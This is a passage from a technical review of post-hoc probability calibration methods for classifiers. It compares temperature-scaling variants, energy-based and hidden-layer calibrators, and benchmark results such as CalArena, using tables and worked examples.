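Platt scaling worsened results in half the cases, so its average gain must come from large improvements on a minority of badly calibrated classifiers. Manokhin and Grønhaug define post-hoc calibrators as functions from probabilities to probabilities and write Platt scaling as a logistic function of the classifier's score. If that score was a probability rather than log-odds, the wrong scale would explain much of the weak result. In *CalArena*, Platt scaling on log-odds did as well as beta calibration on these datasets.

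The studies' results differ more for Venn-Abers, which barely improved on the uncorrected models in the tabular part of *CalArena*. The choice of classifiers probably contributes to this difference. Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak classifiers and did not tune them, whereas Berta and colleagues chose tuned versions of the strongest models on the TabArena leaderboard. Strong models also gained little in Manokhin and Grønhaug's earlier study, where CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, and TabICL, a foundation model, usually had a better log loss without a calibrator.

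That does not prove that calibration harmed the classifiers. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set out of the training data, so the calibrated classifiers learned from fewer examples than the uncalibrated ones. They acknowledge that this could explain the loss, and they ran no significance tests. *CalArena* avoids the difference in training data by comparing the same frozen predictions before and after calibration.

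### Few classes and many

A two-class calibrator can also handle more than two classes in a one-versus-rest scheme. The user fits it separately for each class, treating all the other classes as a single class, and then rescales the corrected probabilities to sum to 1. *CalArena* compares this approach with methods designed for many classes. The table gives the average improvement in Brier score, again in hundredths.

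| Calibrator | TabRepo | TabArena | Vision | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Splines, one-versus-rest | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.39 | – |
| Platt on log-odds, one-versus-rest | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.52 | 0.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
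| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | – |
| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | – |

Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate over the first three benchmarks, reaching almost 0.95 on the vision tasks. Structured vector scaling, which uses the same kind of penalties but no off-diagonal entries, came second. Berta and colleagues developed both methods, but they have published the data and code, so others can check the ranking.

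With three classes, one-versus-rest splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. Adding datasets with four, five and six classes reversed this result. One-versus-rest calibration corrects each class's probability without using how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, so it ignores more information as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, every one-versus-rest method except Platt scaling on log-odds made the predictions worse.

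On the vision tasks, vector scaling, one-versus-rest Platt scaling and the structured methods all did better than temperature scaling, but a single temperature still achieved about four fifths of the best improvement. Ensemble temperature scaling came first on ImageNet, with a win rate of almost 1. It uses fitted weights to average the original prediction, the temperature-scaled prediction and a uniform distribution over all classes. By log loss, however, structured vector scaling and ordinary temperature scaling both did better. The TabArena models needed hardly any correction, and no calibrator improved their Brier score by more than 0.0003.

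Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration did badly on the vision tasks, but structured matrix scaling, which has just as many parameters, did not. Berta and colleagues again ran every method at fixed settings, which puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage. The ranking is also based on the full vector of probabilities, so methods could rank differently for a user who cares only about confidence in the top class.

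*CalArena* contains no language models. When a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), every token in its vocabulary is a class, and only a few of these calibrators could handle that many classes. Berta and colleagues also left out several recent calibrators, some because they had no usable code and others because they were too slow to run on the whole benchmark. The slow ones include a 2020 method that learns flexible corrections without changing the order of the classes, and a 2025 extension of temperature scaling.

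## Calibrators that change their correction with the input or the logit's size

A single temperature either raises the confidence of every prediction or lowers it, but some networks are overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 1 on 100 images and a gap of 3 on another 100, so its confidence is 0.73 on the first group and 0.95 on the second. If it gets 60 of the first group and 98 of the second right, it is overconfident on the first and slightly underconfident on the second. Calibrating each group separately would take temperatures of about 2.5 and 0.77. The best single temperature is 1.08, which gives confidences of 0.72 and 0.94 and lowers the ECE only from 7.9% to 7.7%.

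Real networks show the same pattern. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) grouped a 50-layer network's predictions on CIFAR-100 by margin, the gap between the two largest logits. The network was overconfident overall, with an ECE of 17.5%, but underconfident on images with large margins.

### Predicting a temperature for each input

One remedy is to let a small network choose the temperature. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, sort the logits and feed the ten largest, $z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(10)}$, into a network $g$:

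$$q = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{g(z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(10)})}\right)$$

The network has two hidden layers of five units each and 91 parameters in total. It uses only the logits of the prediction it corrects, unlike local temperature scaling for images.

Parameterized temperature scaling was tested on nine image networks. For a 19-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 13.0% to 3.6%, and the parameterized version lowered it to 0.8%. For MobileNetV2, a small network trained on ImageNet, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 3.0% to 5.9%, while the parameterized version lowered it to 1.4%. Much of this gain may be possible without a neural network in the calibrator, though. Ensemble temperature scaling, which has four parameters, came within 0.05 percentage points of the parameterized version's ECE on three of the five ImageNet networks.

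Fitting the extra parameters also takes more data. With a tenth of the ImageNet calibration set (1,250 images), ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE on average than the parameterized version. With a fifth or more of the set, its ECE was about twice that of the parameterized version.

SMART, which Guo, Tao and colleagues first posted in June 2025, replaces the ten logits with the margin $m = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$. Its network has one hidden layer of 16 units and 49 parameters, however many classes there are. The last step applies $\log(1+e^x)$ and adds 0.1, so the temperature $T(m)$ is always positive and the predicted class never changes. The published formula for parameterized temperature scaling doesn't force the temperature to be positive. In one of the SMART paper's tests on corrupted ImageNet pictures, parameterized temperature scaling cut a network's accuracy from 37.8% to 24.6%.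 Positive temperatures can't change accuracy, so the paper's implementation of that method may have produced negative ones, which reverse the order of the classes.

SMART had a lower ECE than either rival on all ten network-dataset pairs tested with unaltered, balanced data. The table gives the ECE, in per cent, for three of these pairs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

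| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Parameterized | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.53 | 5.61 | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.65 | 2.17 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.62 | 3.60 | 1.23 | 0.48 |

Part of this advantage comes from the loss. SMART minimises a smoothed version of ECE, which is almost exactly what the test measures. When Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted it by log loss instead, its ECE on ViT-B/16 was 3.62%, hardly better than the 3.73% for temperature scaling. The loss doesn't explain the whole advantage, though, because temperature scaling fitted with smoothed ECE still had an ECE of 3.08%. The margin mattered more on ResNet-50, where SMART fitted by log loss had an ECE of 0.93%, against 2.04% for temperature scaling. They compare SMART's log loss only with that of uncorrected networks. On CIFAR-100 it fell from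 1.54 to 1.05 for ResNet-50, but a single temperature might achieve most of that reduction.

Their theoretical case for the margin is weaker than the experiments. They show that the margin limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. To give the top class of $K$ a confidence $\hat p$ above one half, the temperature must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{\log\frac{K-1}{S}} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{m}{\log\frac{1}{S}}, \qquad S = \frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}.$$

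With ten classes, a margin of 2 and a target confidence of 0.8, this gives a temperature range from 0.56 to 1.44. The largest logit alone sets no limit on the temperature. They add that the range narrows as the margin grows, but it actually widens, because both ends are proportional to the margin $m$. A margin of 4 gives a range twice as wide, from 1.12 to 2.89. The original confidence also limits the temperature. With ten classes, lowering a confidence of 0.9 to 0.8 takes a temperature between 1.23 and 1.58. None of these limits helps to decide what the confidence should be.

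### The size of the logit vector

Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Parametric ρ-Norm Scaling Calibration*, use a simpler rule with three fitted numbers. The temperature rises in a straight line with the size of the logit vector:

$$T(z) = \gamma \lVert z \rVert_\rho + \beta, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_\rho = \Bigl(\sum_j |z_j|^\rho\Bigr)^{1/\rho}$$

The norm is the vector's ordinary length when $\rho = 2$. They observed that logits keep growing during training and that networks with larger logits are more confident, so they divide by a quantity that grows with the logits. They fit $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent, try values of $\rho$ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.25, and keep the one with the lowest ECE on the calibration set.

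ρ-norm scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on each of seven combinations of network and dataset. The gap was large for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (0.7% against 3.0%) and on photographs of flowers (4.6% against 8.6%), but negligible on house numbers (0.8% against 0.9%). The gain does not depend on a special loss, unlike SMART's. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, Zhang and Xie fitted both methods by minimizing log loss, and the ECE of ResNet-50 was 0.6% with ρ-norm scaling and 4.8% with temperature scaling. They do not report the log loss.

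The ECE depends strongly on $\rho$. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 0.7% with $\rho = 1.75$ but 4.0% with $\rho = 2.25$, compared with 1.7% for temperature scaling.

The formula also assumes that larger logits need a higher temperature, because $\gamma$ must be positive. In the network at the start of this section, the larger gap needs the lower temperature, so the method could not correct that network if the larger gap came with larger logits. SMART can learn to raise or lower the temperature as the margin grows. On ImageNet, its temperature rose with the margin for ResNet-50, but for ViT-B/16 it was high at both small and large margins and lower in between.

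### One curve for every logit

The third approach leaves the idea of a temperature behind and passes each logit through the same increasing function $f$:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{f(z_k)}}{\sum_j e^{f(z_j)}}$$

Applying the same increasing function $f$ to every logit keeps the logits in order, so the predicted class stays the same. If $f$ is a straight line through zero, this is temperature scaling. If $f$ is curved, it can shrink the gaps between large logits more than the gaps between small ones, or the reverse.

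*Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) proposed this family. It ensures that $f$ increases by using a neural network with positive outputs as the slope and integrating it numerically, which is slow. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, 2026) avoids the integration. Its method, InvLT, uses an ordinary small network for $f$ and trains a second network to recover $u$ from $f(u)$ at 100 points. A continuous function with an inverse must either always increase or always decrease, and a decreasing one would reverse the ranking of the classes and have a very high loss.

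This does not guarantee that $f$ rises everywhere, because the training checks only 100 points and allows small errors, but it seems to work in practice. In a test on CIFAR-10, the classification error stayed at 4.52% with the second network and rose to 4.69% without it.

With 5,000 calibration images, $f$ had 321 parameters for CIFAR-10 and 673 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This count doesn't grow with the number of classes unless the user chooses a larger network. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on the two CIFAR datasets and a 152-layer network on ImageNet.

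| Calibrator | CIFAR-10: ECE | Log loss | CIFAR-100: ECE | Log loss | ImageNet: ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09% | 0.20 | 11.88% | 0.98 | 12.83% | 0.87 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.69% | 0.17 | 4.67% | 0.91 | 2.77% | 0.75 |
| Parameterized temperature scaling | 0.69% | 0.16 | 2.59% | 0.89 | 2.66% | 0.74 |
| Increasing function, 2020 version | 0.66% | 0.15 | 2.48% | 0.79 | 0.56% | 0.67 |
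| InvLT | 0.60% | 0.15 | 1.67% | 0.79 | 0.39% | 0.67 |

Both curved functions achieved a lower log loss than temperature scaling, by 0.12 on CIFAR-100 and 0.08 on ImageNet, while parameterized temperature scaling improved on it by only 0.02 and 0.01. The curve itself therefore seems to help. InvLT's main advantage over the older curved function is speed, since it took 73 seconds to fit on ImageNet instead of 570.

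The ECE results deserve more caution. According to the appendix, Zhao and colleagues chose each method's settings by its ECE on the test images, although the main text says they used the calibration set. Temperature scaling has no settings, so it could not benefit from this. They also seem to have fitted temperature scaling badly. On ImageNet, its average ECE rose from 2.77% with 5,000 calibration images to 6.87% with 25,000, and its log loss rose too. More data should not harm a fit with one parameter, so the search for the temperature probably failed in some of the five runs.

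The older version can also calibrate poorly without tuning. When Tomani and colleagues ran it at fixed settings, its ECE for the 19-layer network on CIFAR-100 was 9.3%, compared with 3.6% for temperature scaling.

A curve can be much simpler than either of these networks. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, use a function whose slope is

$$f'(z) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{a(z-b)}}.$$

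The curve's slope is close to $c$ for logits far below $b$ and falls towards zero above $b$. With two or three fitted parameters, the curve had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all five CIFAR-100 networks tested.

### Which of these methods could run on probabilities?

SMART could run on probabilities instead of logits without any change, because the gap between the two largest logits equals $\log(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)})$ and temperature scaling needs only probabilities. It would therefore also work on a boosted tree. It would need the whole probability vector to apply the temperature, although the two largest probabilities are enough to find it.

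The other three methods depend on the offset. The logits (4, 2) and (14, 12) both give the first class a probability of 0.88. A function that leaves logits up to 3 unchanged and halves the slope above that turns them into (3.5, 2) and (8.5, 7.5). The gap between the logits shrinks from 2 to 1.5 in the first case and to 1.0 in the second, so the probability falls to 0.82 and 0.73 respectively. The table also includes ρ-norm scaling with $\rho = 2$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$.

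| Input | Slope halved above 3 | ρ-norm scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (4, 2) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Logits (14, 12) | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Log-probabilities of either, (−0.13, −2.13) | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Applying any curved function $f$ to each logit makes the calibrated probabilities depend on the offset $c$ added to all the logits. The gap between $f(z_1 + c)$ and $f(z_2 + c)$ is the same for every $c$ only if $f$ has the same slope everywhere, which makes it temperature scaling. Parameterized temperature scaling also depends on the offset because its temperature network, like that of local temperature scaling, receives the raw logits.

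Few of these researchers discuss how their methods depend on the offset, the constant that a network adds to all its logits. Tomani and colleagues specify unnormalised logits as the input, and neither Zhang and Xie nor Zhao and colleagues describe any step that removes the offset. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation*, fit a weight and a bias for each logit by rank, and the result also depends on the offset if the weights differ. They chose not to normalise the logits because engineers already standardise the network's inputs, which they say regularises the scale and distribution of the logits. But standardising the inputs does not fix the offset. Only Qian and colleagues state that their curves, unlike temperature scaling, give a different result when all logits shift by the same amount.

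All three methods could take log-probabilities instead of logits if the user refits them. A function fitted to logits between −5 and 20 won't work for log-probabilities, which are never above zero. In the table, the log-probabilities never reach the bend at 3, so the curve has no effect. A refitted InvLT-style calibrator would apply one increasing function to every probability and rescale the results to sum to one. This naturally extends temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power. Log-probabilities are a less natural choice for ρ-norm scaling, because with many classes the very improbable ones would dominate the norm. Subtracting the log-probabilities' average first would make the norm measure how far apart the logits are.

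None of these studies compared raw logits with log-probabilities for the same method, but two experiments bear on whether the offset helps. In one, Guo, Tao and colleagues tried different inputs to SMART's temperature network on five ImageNet networks. The average ECE was 0.51% with the margin, 0.79% with the largest raw logit, 0.80% with the entropy, 0.89% with all the raw logits and 0.93% with the confidence. The margin doesn't contain the offset, and using all the raw logits instead made the result worse, probably because the temperature network had more to overfit. The largest raw logit did slightly better than the confidence, which is the same quantity without the offset, so the offset may carry some information, but less than the margin does.

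Before applying the curve, Qian and colleagues added a fitted offset, $w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_K z_K$, to every logit. With all weights equal to $-1/K$, this subtracts the average logit. The fitted offset tended to reduce the ECE, but only slightly, so the networks' original offset was already nearly as good as any other of this form.

The way networks learn may explain this. For each training example, the gradient of the log loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the true class and $p_k$ otherwise. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weights across classes. That average starts close to zero when there are many classes, so the average logit should stay small. Subtracting the mean from the log-probabilities would then almost recover the raw logits, and even a calibrator already fitted to raw logits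 could run on probabilities. Some common training algorithms, such as Adam, rescale the step for each weight separately, so their updates need not sum to zero. It is therefore worth checking the average logit on a few hundred examples before relying on this approximation.

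## Calibrators that read the logit offset, hidden layers or gradients

A calibrator that receives only probabilities has to treat all inputs with the same probabilities alike. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on many pictures, and is right on 90% of the photographs but only 50% of the drawings. If the calibration set contains only photographs, 0.9 looks correct. But if half of the new pictures are drawings, the network is right on only 70% of them. A calibrator refitted on labelled examples of this mixture would output 0.7 for every picture, which is too low for photographs and too high for drawings. A calibrator that could distinguish the two could output 0.9 for photographs and 0.5 for drawings.

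Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, simulated three groups of inputs whose true log-odds differed from the model's by −1, 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.73, the true probabilities were therefore 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, yet an ordinary calibration check showed almost no miscalibration. They then found similar hidden errors in many, though not all, combinations of twelve language models and four benchmarks. They look for these groups using only the inputs, the model's confidences and whether its answers were right. The missing information can therefore be found without using the network's internals, though these are convenient because the network computes them anyway.

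### The energy score

The cheapest internal signal is the offset. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used it to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Their energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits with its sign reversed:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The logits (4, 2, 0) and (14, 12, 10) give the same probabilities, but their energies are −4.14 and −14.14. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 picture a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

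The confidence does not reflect this difference, because the logarithm of the top probability is the largest logit plus the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, and the two effects cancel in the sum.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores as detectors by setting each threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. At these thresholds, confidence also accepted 51% of the images from six unfamiliar datasets, while energy accepted 33%. Energy's advantage was much smaller over all possible thresholds. A random CIFAR-10 image had a better score than a random unfamiliar one 91.9% of the time with energy and 90.9% with confidence.

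This comparison is with the top probability alone, not the whole probability vector. The energy equals the average log-probability minus the average logit. If the average logit stays near zero, as it tends to under plain gradient descent, the probabilities alone nearly determine the energy. For example, suppose two ten-class predictions both have a confidence of 0.99 and an average logit of zero. If the other nine classes are equally likely, the energy is −6.1. If one other class has nearly all of the remaining 0.01 and the other eight logits are 15 below the top one, the energy is −12.5. That difference can also be computed from the probabilities, if they are stored accurately. The energy requires raw logits only to the extent that the average logit varies between inputs.

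### Energy-based calibration

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the energy to choose a temperature for each input. They first fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$. Then they compute the energies of the calibration images and of 100 to 3,500 unrelated images, such as textures, on which every prediction counts as wrong. They fit one normal curve, $P_{\text{right}}$, to the energies of the correctly classified images and another, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, to the rest. The temperature is

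$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(E(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(E(x)),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise the squared error of the corrected probabilities.

Oddly, the formula can give an extremely unusual input a lower temperature, and so less caution, than a moderately unusual one. For example, if the curves have means of −12 and −7 and a standard deviation of 2, with $T_0 = 1.5$, $\theta_1 = 2$ and $\theta_2 = 5$, the temperature is 1.1 at an energy of −12 and 2.5 at a moderately unusual −7. At an extremely unusual energy of 0, both curves are almost zero and the temperature returns to 1.5.

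The table gives the ECE, in per cent, averaged over unaltered test images and five levels of corruption such as blur and frost.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Energy-based, without unrelated images | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201, CIFAR-10 | 12.90 | 9.30 | 5.44 | 4.47 |
| DenseNet-201, CIFAR-100 | 22.79 | 11.21 | 6.91 | 5.94 |
| DenseNet-201, ImageNet | 6.99 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 4.92 |
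| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.32 | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.31 |

Without the unrelated images, the method kept most of its gain over temperature scaling on the CIFAR datasets but lost all of it on ImageNet. Kim and Kwon report that it improved on the uncorrected network for unaltered images, but they claim that it beat the other calibrators only on corrupted ones. It lowered the average ECE of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 only from 8.7% to 8.5%.

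Temperature scaling had no access to the unrelated images in these tests. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) considered that unfair, so they gave it the same kind of images in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Temperature scaling with texture images did at least as well as energy-based calibration. Adding the images made a statistically significant difference, but the calibrators did not differ significantly from one another when all of them had the images.

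The result also held for classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2. On six of the eight tasks, temperature scaling with texture images gave the best calibration averaged over familiar and shifted data. Much of the apparent benefit of reading the offset therefore came from better calibration data.

The extra images probably work by raising the temperature for every input, because the network is always wrong about them. This helps on shifted data, where networks tend to be overconfident, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that it often made calibration worse on familiar data. When they averaged the predictions of three networks, the extra images often made calibration worse on both kinds of data.

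### Why the same offset harms vector scaling

Vector scaling on raw logits did badly on ImageNet, and its use of the offset may be part of the reason. The offset could still be informative. In vector scaling, an unusually high offset favours the classes with larger weights, even though it isn't evidence for those classes in particular. The same weights also have to correct each class's confidence, so vector scaling can't adjust the offset's effect separately.

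Energy-based calibration lets the offset change only the temperature, so the class with the largest logit stays first. If the temperature were 2 at an energy of −4.14 and 1 at −14.14, the logits (4, 2, 0) would receive a confidence of 0.665 and the logits (14, 12, 10) a confidence of 0.867. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments on street scenes and brain scans showed how the offset can harm matrix scaling, argues that calibrated probabilities should not depend on the offset "unless explicitly modeled". It mentions energy methods as a case where the offset may be useful.

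However, using the offset only to set the temperature is not enough to make it useful. The local temperature networks in those experiments did this too, and they performed no better with raw logits than with log-probabilities.

### Replacing the last layer

KCal, introduced in *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022), does not use the logits. A network's last hidden layer represents each input as a list of numbers, from which the final layer computes the logits. KCal replaces the final layer with a comparison to labelled examples.

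It first trains a small network on the original training data to compress the list to at most 32 numbers, or 128 for ImageNet, so that distances between the compressed lists help to predict the class. It then compresses the calibration examples and stores them with their labels. For a new input $x$, the probability of class $k$ is the share of the total similarity that comes from examples of that class:

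$$q_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \phi(x, x_i)}{\sum_i \phi(x, x_i)}$$

The similarity $\phi$ falls with distance, at a rate the user fits on the calibration set. If a picture has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two cats and 0.5 to a dog, the probability of cat is (0.9 + 0.6)/2.0 = 0.75.

Lin and colleagues prove that these probabilities become fully calibrated as the calibration set grows, but convergence can be very slow. The squared error of the underlying density estimates shrinks in proportion to $m^{-4/(d+4)}$, where $m$ is the number of examples in the rarest class and $d$ is the length of the compressed list. With $d = 32$, halving that error takes 512 times as many examples.

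The experiments are more encouraging. All figures are percentages, and the ECE columns show temperature scaling first and KCal second.

| Network and data | ECE | Classwise ECE | Accuracy before and after KCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 2.77 / 1.50 | 5.27 / 4.32 | 92.09 / 92.37 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 | 3.03 / 3.07 | 5.82 / 4.62 | 87.53 / 87.55 |
| Inception-ResNet, ImageNet | 3.52 / 1.43 | 3.25 / 1.94 | 80.44 / 79.64 |
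| ResNet, brain recordings | 4.45 / 2.62 | 8.96 / 2.03 | 58.53 / 66.32 |
| The same, with separate patients | 5.00 / 4.34 | 8.97 / 4.68 | 58.68 / 61.67 |

KCal's advantage is clearest in the classwise errors, which a single temperature can't correct individually. The last two rows come closest to testing calibration on shifted data. In the first, the calibration and test recordings could come from the same patients, so KCal could learn about the patients it would be tested on. When the two sets had different patients, the gain was much smaller. In that test, Dirichlet calibration, which needs only probabilities, reached 63.2% accuracy and a slightly better Brier score than KCal, though the difference was well within the variation between runs. Some of KCal's advantage over temperature scaling therefore comes from its flexibility rather than from using the hidden layer.

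### Distance to the training data

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, use hidden layers to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Their density-aware calibration works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network. At each chosen layer, average the output over the positions in the image, scale the result to length 1 and store it.
2. For a new image, compute the same vector at each layer $l$ and its distance $s_l$ to the $k$-th nearest stored vector. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.
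3. Divide the logits by $S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l s_l$. The layer weights can't be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence.
4. Apply another calibrator, such as temperature scaling, to the result.

They fit the weights on an ordinary calibration set, without shifted or unrelated images. With one layer, $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$, a distance of 0.2 gives a divisor of 1.4, and the logits (4, 2, 0) then yield a confidence of 0.77. For the same logits, a distance of 0.6 gives a divisor of 2.2 and a confidence of 0.64.

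The fit relied on a few hidden layers in each network, never on the logit layer. The method hardly needs the logit offset either, because $S(x)$ acts as a temperature and the method could divide log-probabilities by it instead of logits.

The table again averages the ECE, in per cent, over unaltered images and five levels of corruption.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | With density-aware calibration |
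|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 |
| BiT-M, ImageNet | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

In six comparisons, the addition changed the ECE of temperature scaling on unaltered images by at most half a percentage point, up or down. Its benefit on corrupted images varied by network. It nearly halved the average error of VGG16 but did not help Xception. For the vision transformer, it only undid the harm from temperature scaling.

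The results were equally uneven under realistic shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the method helped substantially on mammograms but had little effect on chest X-rays and two sets of everyday photographs. On tissue slides with a different stain, it made two of the calibrators worse.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is more valuable with newer networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. But on heavily corrupted pictures, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 at the highest. The temperature was fitted to clean pictures, where confidence was too low, so it also raised confidence on corrupted pictures, where accuracy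 was lower. A calibrator that recognised corruption could avoid this. All four calibrators in the comparison used only the network's output, so it didn't test whether using hidden layers would solve the problem.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea from image classification to the detection of three-dimensional objects. It trains a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common a set of features is, instead of storing training examples. It uses this estimate to adjust the temperature for each possible object.

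### Changing the input

Neural Clamping, by Tang, Chen and Ho (2022), in *Neural Clamping*, adds the same learned pattern $\delta$ to every image before the network processes it, and divides the resulting logits by a temperature:

$$q(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x+\delta)}{T}\right)$$

To fit $\delta$, the user needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, which requires gradients through the whole network. After fitting, the user only has to add the pattern and apply the temperature, and probabilities are enough for this.

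Tang and colleagues fit both parts with focal loss, $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. A positive $\gamma$ reduces the weight of examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. They chose the $\gamma$ that gave the lowest ECE on the calibration set. The table gives ECE in per cent and separates the effect of the input pattern from that of the loss.

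| Network and data | Temperature scaling, log loss | Temperature chosen by ECE | Neural Clamping, log loss | Neural Clamping, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.85 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 3.08 | 2.07 | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 1.90 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 2.51 | 0.66 | 2.55 | 0.63 |

With log loss, the pattern brought almost no benefit over temperature scaling and sometimes did harm. On DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, a single temperature chosen by ECE gave most of the same advantage. The best case for the pattern is ResNet-110, where the jointly fitted temperature alone gave an ECE of 1.19%. Adding the pattern lowered ECE to 0.85% but also lowered accuracy from 74.15% to 73.69%.

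The theoretical argument is also inconclusive. It shows that, to a first approximation, a suitable pattern increases the entropy of the predictions at a given temperature. A higher temperature would do that too, and greater entropy helps only if the network is overconfident. All the tests used familiar data, a limitation that Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the network | What the user keeps after fitting | A replacement breaks it if |
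|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based calibration | Raw logits | Two normal curves and three numbers | It exposes only probabilities |
| KCal | Last hidden layer | The compressing network and labelled, compressed examples | Its last hidden layer has a different width |
| Density-aware calibration | Several named hidden layers, plus the output | Training features and a weight for each layer | Its layers have different names or widths |
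| Neural Clamping | Gradients back to the input, for fitting | One input pattern and a temperature | It takes inputs of a different size |

Of the four methods, only energy-based calibration could run on boosted trees. Their output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradients for Neural Clamping. None of the four could run on a standard random forest.

These methods differ greatly in how much storage they need. For 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, KCal keeps 160,000 numbers, about 0.2% of the size of the vision transformer it calibrates. Density-aware calibration can need far more. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has width 512, so storing the features of 50,000 training images takes 25.6 million numbers for that layer alone, more than twice the network's 11 million weights. For ImageNet, Tomani and colleagues kept only 1% of the training images.

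Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer has a different width of 2,048, makes KCal stop with an error message. Retraining the same ResNet-18 from a different random start causes a failure that is harder to notice, because the widths still match but the individual numbers no longer describe the same features. KCal and density-aware calibration would then compare new features with old ones and return plausible but meaningless probabilities. To repair either method, the user has to run the stored examples through the new network and refit the rest. Density-aware calibration needs the original training images for this, and KCal needs them to train its compressing network, but a hospital that bought the network may not have them.

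## Moving a fitted calibrator to another network

KCal can fail to run at all when the user replaces the network. Calibrators that use only probabilities generally avoid this problem. But a calibrator that runs on the new network can still give inaccurate probabilities, because it was fitted to the old network's errors.

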